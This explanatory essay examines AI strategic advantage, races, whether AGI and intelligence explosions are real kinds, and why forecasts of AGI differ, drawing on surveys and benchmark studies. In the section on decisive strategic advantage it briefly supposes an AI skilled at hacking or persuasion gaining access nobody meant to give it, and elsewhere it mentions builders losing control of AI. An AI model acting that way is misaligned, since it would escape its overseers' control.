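Advanced AI chips meet every part of the test. Developers need them to train and run models, newcomers struggle to make them, and there are few suppliers, so a government can deny them to a particular rival. Simpler chips, such as those in washing machines, do not qualify. Ding and Dafoe show the harm that too broad a category can do. In 1986 the United States negotiated limits on imports of machine tools in general, although Japan dominated only a few types. The limits held back new European suppliers who could have made America less dependent on Japan.

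Even well-targeted controls can hurt the country that imposes them. American companies had about half of the world market for chip-making equipment when Ding and Dafoe wrote. Refusing to sell it to China would exploit China's dependency, but could also shift sales to European and Japanese competitors and weaken America's own cumulative advantage.

Ding and Dafoe do not discuss model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs to run a copy of it. The result of applying their test to weights depends on who has the weights and how old they are.

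| Asset | Importance | Externality | Does it fall mainly on one nation? | Strategic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | High | Few suppliers, hard for newcomers to copy | Yes | Yes |
| Secret weights of a leading model | High | Theft harms the country as well as the company | Yes, while they stay secret | Yes, probably for months |
| Published weights of a leading model | High | Anyone can build on them | Only partly | Much less |
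| Weights of an obsolete model | Low | Little | No | No |

If a foreign spy steals a company's model weights, the company bears only part of the harm to its country, so it may spend too little on security. Parrack calls America's lead "functionally illusory" if China can take much of it overnight through theft or distillation. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts also credit Chinese efficiency for the narrowing gap. Because a thief still needs chips, theft would erase a lead in models more easily than a lead in computing power.

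Published weights can still help the country they come from. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, credits permissive licences and low prices with spreading Chinese AI around the world and helping Chinese laboratories improve each other's work faster.

Ding and Dafoe think that dependency gets too much attention in AI policy and that infrastructure matters most, because AI could improve a wide range of industries. If so, a government that guards its chips but neglects the use of AI is protecting the smaller part of its advantage. Their formula has no units, so it can't be used to calculate how much smaller that part is, and it is most useful for ruling out assets that aren't strategic.

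### Is there a race?

Countries are in a race only if they share a goal, gain something by reaching it first and have some knowledge of where the others are. The United States and China may not share a goal. In its 2024 annual report, the same congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Mateusz cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who pointed out that the report gave no evidence that China intended to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz himself thought in early 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party mostly wanted specific applications of AI. *Two Loops* describes a contest that countries win through widespread adoption and steady improvement rather than a single breakthrough model. If America is trying to build superintelligence and China is trying to fill its factories with AI, each could be the first to reach its own goal. But China's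 aims could change, possibly in response to an American crash programme.

The advantage of being first is small so far, at least for models. According to the Stanford report, American and Chinese models have swapped places at the top several times since early 2025, and DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. Ding and Dafoe expect the military advantage of being first to vary. An army that uses AI to recognise objects in photographs relies on open civilian research that its rivals can also use. Complex weapons are harder to copy because the knowledge needed to build them is spread across an organisation, so a rival that stole the blueprints of a stealth fighter might still be unable to build one.

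The prize would be far larger if the leader's AI could improve itself faster than its rivals' AI. Winning could also harm the leader. Mateusz quotes a critic who calls the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either builds AI that nobody can control.

Competitors know only roughly how advanced their rivals' AI is, since companies test their best models in private before releasing them. A government that wrongly believes it is a month behind may cut corners on safety just as it would if the belief were true. More information might calm a race between rivals, or intensify it by revealing that they really are close.

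The word "race" fits companies that sell similar models to the same customers better than it fits the whole rivalry between America and China. It fits the two governments only if both want the same capability and expect a lasting benefit from having it first.

### What different doctrines mean by advantage

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* groups expert opinion by what people expect from superintelligence, and being ahead means something different in each doctrine. In the dominance doctrine, it means having a decisive strategic advantage, enough to neutralise everyone else's defences easily. The extinction doctrine largely shares this view of AI's power but holds that the builders would lose control. The advantage would then belong to the AI, and a country six months ahead would only be six months closer to disaster. In the replacement doctrine, AI does people's work faster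 and more cheaply but does not let one state prevail over all the others, so being ahead means having ordinary economic and military strength.

The doctrines also give people reasons to watch different measures. Someone who expects dominance should look mainly at the best models and the speed of research, while someone who expects replacement should look at adoption. For the extinction doctrine, the most important question is whether developers can control what they build, and none of the five measures shows whether they can.

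*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that comes close to giving its owner dominance through AI. It treats advantage as very large but still preventable by rivals, so a project that gets too far ahead becomes a target. Critics doubt that rivals could recognise the right moment to act, since AI improves gradually and much of the work is secret. If the critics are right, a country could build up a dangerous advantage without ever taking a step that clearly justified an attack.

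### A secret found twice

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models in recent months. The companies told the US government, but they did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods that rely on different mathematics and should also withstand quantum computers.

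Three days earlier, US agencies had said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch to post-quantum encryption faster. Britain's cybersecurity officials also confirmed the discovery.

Neither company gains an advantage over the other, because both found weaknesses. But they and the US government may have an advantage over anyone who still uses the affected encryption and does not know how to break it. How useful that advantage is for spying depends on whether the attack is practical, which is not clear from the public statements. Researchers expect attacks to improve (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

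The double discovery suggests that the secret will not last. If two companies found such weaknesses at around the same time, it was probably because their models were generally capable, not because one team was lucky. A rival with equally good models could find them too. If the American models did so in October 2026 and Chinese models are six to nine months behind, a Chinese company could make the same discovery between April and July 2027. This estimate is rough, because unreleased American models may be further ahead than public ones, and because everyone now knows from the announcement that there is something to find. China may also already know about the weaknesses.

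Repairs to vulnerable systems shorten the advantage further. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Anyone else can do the same, including America's rivals, and each organisation that follows the NSA's advice removes itself as a target. By warning the public, the government made the discovery less useful for spying in order to improve defence, which is sensible if others are likely to find the weaknesses soon. The warning also fits Ding and Dafoe's test, because a bank that delays the switch puts its customers and partners at risk as well as itself, and may move too slowly without pressure from the state.

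The timing helps defenders. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there could not be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its old encryption (quoted in Willison 2026). But the replacements may have faults too. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay 2026) reports that earlier the same week Anthropic had announced that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption. Outside experts judged the attack impractical, and the joint statement describes the two discoveries as unrelated.

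Switching to new encryption cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. For example, a spy agency might copy a file in 2026 that has to stay secret until 2036. The file is at risk if the agency learns a practical way to decrypt it before then, even if the owner switched to new encryption in 2027.

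The discovery is therefore a strategic advantage, but far from a decisive one. It lasts perhaps a year against organisations that repair their systems quickly, and much longer against slower ones and for reading old messages. The ability to find the next weakness first could last longer. It depends on having better models and more computing power than anyone else, and on being able to replace one's own encryption before a rival catches up.

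## Whether these terms pick out anything real

The threshold for AGI might be a convention, like the age of legal adulthood. Many countries set that age at 18, although nothing in particular happens to the body on that birthday. If AGI is similar, evidence can show how capable AI is, but people still have to decide how capable it must be to count as AGI. People often ask when AGI will arrive as if the threshold already existed. If it does, better evidence will eventually show where it is.

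Some writers think these terms name real kinds of thing. Others think that the terms express values as well as facts, that people chose their boundaries to suit a purpose, or that people should stop using them. The right answer may differ from term to term.

### Natural kinds and property clusters

Philosophers call a group a *natural kind* if it reflects the structure of the world rather than human interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives zinc as an example, and "culinary vegetables" as a group that reflects what people want to cook. A single word can also cover two kinds, as "jade" covers two different minerals.

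On the strictest view, there can be no smooth transition between natural kinds. A chlorine atom has 17 protons and an argon atom has 18, and nothing lies between them. AGI fails this test because abilities come in degrees, but many biological species also fail it because they evolved gradually from one another. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser standard, under which a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism. Dogs tend to have fur, four legs and a bark because they share ancestors, but an animal can lack one of these properties and still be a dog.

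Such a kind is useful for prediction. Someone who learns that an animal is a dog can guess much more about it. But someone who learns that an object belongs to the class of "round and green things", an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds*, learns only that it is round and green.

The best argument that AGI is a real kind is that many abilities may depend on the same capacity to learn and plan. If they do, a system that could learn any job could also do research, run a company and outwit the people supervising it. The choice of definition would then hardly matter, because AI would meet all the competing definitions at about the same time.

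### Do AI abilities rise together?

If this argument is right, models that are good at one thing should be good at others. Psychologists use factor analysis to look for the same pattern in people. This method finds the few underlying dimensions that best account for differences in many test scores. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation between people. Three other studies also find one dominant dimension in AI: Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

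| Study | Data | Variation on the main dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 versions of models, 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023, with missing scores estimated | About half |

These figures don't show that AI is more "general" than people. Models differ in ability far more than people do, which makes their abilities look more closely connected. Newer models also tend to be better at everything, which has the same effect. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the main dimension's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu found a drop from 75% to 60% on a slightly different measure, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true drop could be zero. So even among models released at the same time, those that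 do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest.

This is good evidence that general ability is worth measuring. It is much weaker evidence for a real threshold, because abilities can be correlated without changing sharply at any point. People with long arms usually have long legs, but there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. For AGI to be a natural threshold, many abilities would have to change together over a narrow range of general ability, as several properties of water change when it boils. Nobody has shown that they do, and it would be hard to show. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large increase in capability, or the reverse, so an apparent jump might come from the scale.

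The correlations don't show what causes them either. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which a single ability drives performance on every task, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work on each ability separately because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. In the contingent world, a cluster of abilities could still count as a kind in Boyd's sense, because market demand would hold it together, but only while companies kept paying to develop each one.

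Some evidence suggests that the contingent world is closer to the truth. Epoch AI found a second, much smaller dimension on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out. They were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits what Anthropic was trying to build. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 open models and found a general factor that rose steadily with model size. After accounting for general ability, it also found that training a model to follow instructions improved that skill but tended to go with worse results on a test of flexible reasoning. Both findings are weak, because Epoch AI's second dimension was barely distinguishable from noise and *AI Cartography* used data from an older leaderboard without the leading commercial models. As a better test, Epoch AI suggests measuring an unusual ability that no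 developer has trained for to see whether it follows the general trend. Outsiders would struggle to do this because they don't know what is in the training data.

Krakauer thinks the general factor is already breaking up. It explained 92% of the variation in scores among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models from the period when developers began training them to reason at length. But the later group contains just four models, and random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a main dimension of roughly 60%. Krakauer also removed the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative. He takes this as a sign of hidden specialisation, but if five benchmarks contribute about equally to a general factor, removing it forces the average remaining correlation to about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. Zhu used far more models,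 with data up to July 2026, and still found only one dimension that stood out from chance. Using three dimensions instead of one average score improved predictions of the economic benchmarks only slightly, from 77% to 81% of the variation.

These four studies also compare models only with each other. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that AI systems differ in overall level but have similar profiles. They are strong in language and factual memory, and weak in planning actions and in object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight). If every model has the same weak points, their scores can be perfectly correlated even if AI overtakes people in language years before it does in planning.

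*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) scores people and models on the same four scales. A single scale would not work, because most people score almost perfectly on visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite. On these scales, AI had passed every human group in scientific knowledge by August 2026, but had not passed the experts in abstract puzzles. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, so the result relies heavily on assumptions. If it is roughly right, human level is several thresholds that AI crosses years apart, which is the opposite of what the argument for a real kind predicts.

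### AGI as a contested term or a useful line

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described *essentially contested concepts*, such as art and democracy, which combine description with evaluation. Two people can agree on every fact about a country's elections and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because they care about different facts. Aguilera Briones argues that AGI is similar, since calling a system intelligent praises it as well as describing it. For example, the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues gives storing new memories the same weight as mathematics, and no experiment could show that this weight is correct. Aguilera Briones therefore expects that evidence about capabilities will not end the dispute by itself. He leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, one of which is that the rival sides recognise a shared example of the concept.

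This helps explain why people who saw the same test results for GPT-6 Astra disagreed about whether it was AGI. But "essentially" is probably too strong. People could argue about democracy forever, but a system would meet nearly every definition of AGI if it outperformed every person at every task, including physical ones, and learned new tasks as efficiently as people do. The dispute is about systems below that level, and it may end once AI reaches it.

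Another view is that AGI is a line people draw because it is useful, like a speed limit. There is no true speed limit to discover, but some limits are better than others. Matthijs Maas takes this approach in his survey for the Institute for Law & AI. A line can still be wrong if it stops tracking what it was meant to control, which Maas calls "governance misspecification".

A category can be drawn for a purpose and still pick out something real. The philosopher John Dupré holds that the world contains many real, overlapping groups, and that people's interests determine which ones they use. Florists count calla lilies as lilies and botanists do not, and neither is mistaken. Similarly, systems that learn efficiently and systems that can do most paid work might be two real groups that only partly overlap. "AGI" would then be a word for more than one kind of thing, like "jade", which refers to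 two different minerals. This view fits the evidence better than the idea that there is a single hidden threshold or that the whole subject is a matter of convention.

### Should people stop using the term AGI?

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI would not mark a clear turning point. The atomic bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and it changed the world at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI, because no level of capability stands out from those just above and below it, and the economic effects depend on decades of adoption. They conclude that a company's announcement that it has built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

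They also argue that every type of definition fails. Definitions based on impact, such as OpenAI's, describe the state of the world instead of a system. Whether AI can outperform medical researchers, for instance, depends partly on whether people allow it to run experiments on patients. Definitions based on humanlike inner workings are very hard to test, and those based on test results encourage developers to train for the tests.

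The claim that AGI has no sharp boundary fits the benchmark evidence, but the claim that nothing important happens quickly is weaker. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI's models found mattered to governments immediately, long before any slow change in the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was a specific capability and that nobody needed to call the models AGI to respond to it, which is a good reason to watch for specific capabilities. Declaring that AGI has arrived can also have effects even if the term refers to nothing, just as a false rumour can cause a bank run. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the value of AI companies may depend partly on their promises of AGI.

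In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as an aim and describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an "illusion of consensus", in which a shared word hides that researchers want different things. Another is "generality debt", in which developers put off deciding what a system is for by saying it will be able to do anything. They recommend that researchers pursue several specific goals and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

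Their advice is sound for anyone designing an experiment, since "make progress towards AGI" does not specify what would count as failure. But they accept that privacy and fairness are contested too, and hardly anyone proposes to abandon those words. The goal they suggest for researchers who still want a single one, "supporting and benefiting human beings", is at least as vague as AGI. People also need some term for broad ability, since a general factor can be measured. The evidence is a good reason to stop treating AGI as an event, but not to stop talking about how general and capable AI is.

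### The intelligence explosion as a kind of process

An intelligence explosion is a better candidate for a natural kind because its definition specifies a mechanism. Processes can be natural kinds too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists "hurricane" with "water" and "dog" among the categories that support prediction. *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems* (Serpico and Guala, 2025) extends the idea to changing systems, with cancer and the rise and fall of nations as case studies. A hurricane draws heat from warm seawater, which strengthens its winds, and stronger winds draw up more heat. This feedback does not depend on the wind speed at which meteorologists chose to start calling a storm a hurricane.

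In the simple model of AI research described earlier, people also don't choose where the dividing line falls. Progress speeds up if *r*, the number of software doublings for each doubling of research, is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1. A nuclear chain reaction has a similar line: it grows only if each split atom causes more than one other to split, on average. Knowing that *r* is above 1 would let people predict several other things, such as that progress will accelerate without extra chips and that the leading project's software advantage will grow. The definition also avoids part of the problem with scales, because it concerns how much research AI can do, not how intelligent it is.

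However, a well-defined kind may have no members. Chemists once believed in a gas called phlogisticated air, which turned out not to exist as they understood it. The same could be true here, because nobody yet knows whether *r* is above or below 1. The line at 1 is also much sharper in the model than it would be in practice. If the first doubling takes a year, software becomes 32 times as good in 4.7 years when *r* is 1.05 and in 5.4 years when it is 0.95, and an observer would struggle to tell the two cases apart. How much acceleration counts as an "explosion" is still a matter of choice.

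Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen, but they want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement. They add that definitions of AGI would not provide this warning, because AI could reach either AGI or recursive self-improvement while still far from the other.

Transformative AI has a much weaker claim to be a natural kind. A surveillance network, a workforce of AI agents and an automated scientist could all qualify, but they need share only the size of their effects. The category resembles "things to take from one's home during a fire", which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives as an example of an arbitrary class. A passport, a laptop and a cat belong together only because of the fire, though the list is very useful to someone whose house is burning. Karnofsky's definition also had a practical purpose. It makes sense to ask whether the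 definition serves that purpose, but not whether it captures what transformative AI really is.

Whether takeoff has a natural starting point depends on the process behind it. If an intelligence explosion occurs, takeoff could start when AI's improvements to itself begin to speed up further improvements. Otherwise, people choose where takeoff begins and ends, though the time between those two points is still a fact about the world.

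### Decisive strategic advantage as a relation

A decisive strategic advantage is a relation between actors, so no AI system can have one in isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which belongs to a system, from power, which depends on its surroundings. Testing a model therefore can't show whether its owner has such an advantage. The advantage could vanish without any change to the model, for example if a rival moved its nuclear missiles to submarines that the model's owner could not find.

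A complete claim about strategic advantage has to specify who has the advantage, over whom and when. It also has to specify what losses the holder would accept. That is a question of values, so the term is something like what W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can keep AI under control however capable it becomes, because people design the environment in which it operates. This doesn't follow, because greater capability can lead to greater power, even though the two are different. For example, an AI system that was very good at hacking or persuasion might change its environment and gain access that nobody meant to give it.

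### Vague boundaries and dates of arrival

The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't show that AGI isn't real. The *sorites paradox*, named after the Greek word for a heap, illustrates why. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. Repeating this step leads to the false conclusion that a million grains are not a heap. Similarly, a system that can do one task out of 10,000 is not AGI, and one extra task never seems to make the difference, so the same reasoning would lead to the conclusion that a system that can do all 10,000 is not AGI either.

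Philosophers disagree about which step is wrong, but almost all reject the conclusion. Day turns into night without a sharp boundary, yet noon is still different from midnight. Vagueness does affect when we can say AGI arrived, though. One approach is to consider every reasonable way of making the definition precise. A system is definitely AGI if it qualifies under all of them, definitely not if it qualifies under none, and borderline otherwise. AGI's arrival can then be dated to any time in the period when AI is a borderline case, but not outside it.

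If AGI means matching people in scientific knowledge, work as an agent and abstract puzzles, its date depends on which people are meant. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates that AI matched skilled generalists in about August 2026, and forecasts that it will match experts in their field between spring and mid-2027 and top performers in mid-2028 at the earliest. The choice of comparison group therefore moves the date by almost two years, even without any disagreement about AI itself. The later dates may be too late, because the forecasts came out just before GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than earlier models on a newer set of puzzles. Four of the ten runs of the statistical model also gave different answers, with AI still below the average person in abstract puzzles.

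Definitions of AGI vary, but no reasonable one puts its arrival in 2019, when OpenAI's GPT-2 struggled to keep to one subject. More data would make it clearer when AI meets each definition, but would not show which definition is right. The choice matters more if progress is slow. If AI went from skilled generalist to top performer in a month, nearly any definition would give practically the same date. If that took ten years, people could argue for the whole decade about whether AGI had arrived, even if they all understood correctly what the systems could do.

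## How much disagreement between forecasts comes from definitions

One forecaster expects AGI by 2030 and another expects it no earlier than 2045. They may disagree about the future of AI, or they may expect the same events but apply "AGI" to different ones. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers proposed a test for telling these cases apart, in which both people restate their claims without the disputed word. The dispute was only about the word if no disagreement remains, but not if they still disagree about something that was part of the original argument.

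The philosopher William James gave a classic example of a dispute over definitions. A squirrel clings to a tree trunk and moves as a man circles the tree, so that the trunk always stays between them. James's friends agreed about where the man and the squirrel were, but argued about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

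Two forecasters who give different dates for AGI may only be using the term differently. One may mean that a system will be able to do most office tasks by 2030, and the other that companies won't have replaced most office workers before 2045. Each could accept the other's claim. But if one gives an 80% chance that some system could do an accountant's whole job in 2030, and the other gives 5%, they disagree about what AI will be able to do.

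### The survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, contains the largest set of forecasts with written definitions. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They invited about 20,000 people, and 15% took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, they paid respondents and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting only people with strong views. They also gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question to see whether the wording affected the answers.

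Two of the questions concern complete automation. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" is reached when "machines could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| | HLMI (every task) | Full automation of labor (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
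| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

The 50% dates are 69 years apart. Both definitions in the questionnaire include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so neither question is about deployment. Sarma and colleagues, in their study for RAND, write instead that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would mean the two questions were about different events and would make a long gap reasonable. They also attribute to this survey a definition from an older one, in which machines only have to do most professions as well as a typical person. That standard is far lower than "every task", so it too makes the gap look more natural than it is.

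The two questions are nearly equivalent. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job, even though a system that can do only 90% of tasks may be unable to do most jobs. The occupation question's condition is, if anything, slightly easier to meet, because the machines only have to be possible to build, so its date should be no later than 2047.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, which also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022. One possible cause is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that job may have led them to give later dates. Another difference is that only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would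 continue without major disruption.

Chalmers's test is meant for people who hold definite opinions, so it doesn't fit this result well. Similar groups of researchers gave very different dates for practically the same event, most likely because many of them had no settled forecast and formed one as they answered. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

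Forecasts also depended on the form of the answer, even when the definition of HLMI was the same. The 50% date was 17 years away for respondents who gave the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and 34 years away for those who gave the chance of HLMI by a particular year.

By contrast, a real change to the definition seems to have made little difference. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) presents a 2019 survey that asked when machines would do 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is much easier than doing every task, yet the 50% date was 2060. Under the stricter definition, it was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. The surveys had different respondents, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that researchers respond more to how a question is put than to what it requires.

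*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) treats tasks and occupations as two versions of one question and pools the answers. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski pools the answers because people otherwise choose the date they like. Of seven academic works that cited either result, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. A single figure prevents this selective citation, but it could also hide how unstable the answers are. The year 2073 is a compromise between two ways of asking, and few researchers may expect automation around then.

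AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon". The 2023 answers predate AI models that reason at length and most coding agents, so they are now better evidence of how researchers respond to such questions than of when machines will be able to do all work.

### What forecasting platforms ask

On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, people predict events and later receive scores for accuracy. Someone eventually has to decide whether each event happened, so "AGI" by itself is too vague. Metaculus has two well-known questions that replace it with lists of tests:

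- "Weakly general" AI has to pass a modest version of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well in a school mathematics exam and explore a level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.
- "General" AI has to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to catch it out, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a model car from a kit.

Two people who disagree about whether a system "really" has general intelligence can usually agree on whether it assembled the car. But they may no longer be forecasting what they care about. A system could pass every test on the longer list and still be unable to hold a job, because none of the tests lasts for weeks.

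Sarma and colleagues think that such criteria make the dates on these platforms earlier than those in surveys, because a narrow target is easier to reach than a broad one. This is probably true overall, but a list of criteria can also make the date later, because one system has to pass all the tests. A company with an excellent model may see no reason to teach it to build toy cars, so the date depends partly on whether anyone tries.

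Keeping the criteria fixed makes it easier to see when people change their minds about AI. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus put AGI at about 2070. The median was 2039 in 2023, 2031 in 2025 and about 2033 in early 2026. By 2025, forecasts for both "weak" and "strong" AGI had gone from about fifty years away to about five, even where the criteria included robotics. A change of definition can't explain most of that shift. New evidence about AI is the obvious cause, although different people may also have joined the platform.

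### Forecasts with a shared definition

People who receive the same definition often give different forecasts, which suggests that definitions don't cause most of the disagreement. In the 2023 survey, respondents read the same definition of HLMI and gave their chance of it arriving within 20 years in the same format. The median answer was 30%, but 15% of respondents said 4% or less and another 15% said 75% or more.

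The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has run a more careful exercise since June 2025. Every month it puts new questions to a panel that includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in predicting geopolitical events). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words to explain their answers.

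The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey wave from April and May 2026 in which panelists made forecasts about AGI. To count as AGI, a system had to be on sale and outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. It could cost up to five times as much as human labour. Panelists gave the chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed, and a date for this, assuming it happened.

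The median expert put the chance of it happening before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it does, they gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. For someone with exactly these views, the overall chance would reach 50% around 2057.

This AGI should in most respects be easier to achieve than HLMI, since it excludes physical work and can cost more than human workers. The panel also answered two and a half years after the researchers, following rapid progress, yet its date is later than 2047. The panel's definition is stricter in a few ways, such as requiring the system to be on sale and not just feasible, but the choice of experts and how they were asked probably matter at least as much.

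The panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave similar median forecasts for how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026: 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours. They differed more on when AI would manage eight-hour tasks. Experts said 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. Both questions use the same measure, so the wider spread must come from different expectations about progress.

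A forecast can be misreported even when its criteria are clear. In one survey, expert panelists considered a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. They predicted what share of the panel would say that this scenario best matched actual progress, and the average answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but someone could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario and still think it almost impossible. After readers objected, the institute that published the report corrected it to match the question.

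### Disagreement about risk

Disagreement about AI risk has also persisted despite long efforts to resolve it. In 2022 the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 88 superforecasters and dozens of experts, who debated for months. Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The experts' figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%, but there is little room to disagree about what "extinction" means.

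Some of the difference between risk estimates may still come from how people answer. In related work, college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. They gave far lower figures after seeing the odds of other unlikely events. AI experts may be less easily swayed, because they know the subject and are used to working with numbers.

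The institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a smaller project, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It had 22 participants, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds, but they expected the answer to one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap.

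The two groups' forecasts were much closer on a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and counted very low well-being and large falls in population as well as extinction. The worried group put the chance of such harm from AI at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Much of the dispute about whether AI is "dangerous" was therefore about when the harm would come and how severe it would be.

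Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain some, but not all, of the disagreement over AGI. They point out that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They do not measure how much each cause contributes. That would require giving clearly different definitions to random groups of the same experts, and the task and occupation questions are too similar to serve as those definitions.

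According to the RAND study, the rest of the disagreement comes from three factual questions: whether larger versions of current AI systems will be enough for AGI or new ideas are needed, how quickly AI would spread through the economy, and how fast it would improve after reaching human level.

If models that cost $10 billion or more to train do well on unfamiliar problems, that will support the view that current methods are enough. Evidence about the spread of AI is harder to interpret, because small effects on productivity could mean either that AI will always spread slowly or that a large gain is still to come.

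### Different views of history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide people into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will do so. They argue that the two groups disagree less about the technology itself than about how technology has changed in the past and will change in future.

They identify three questions that divide the camps: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and what path technological progress follows. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that each technology eventually stops improving but believes a better one always takes over, so overall progress keeps accelerating. A sceptic can read the same history as a series of booms that ended.

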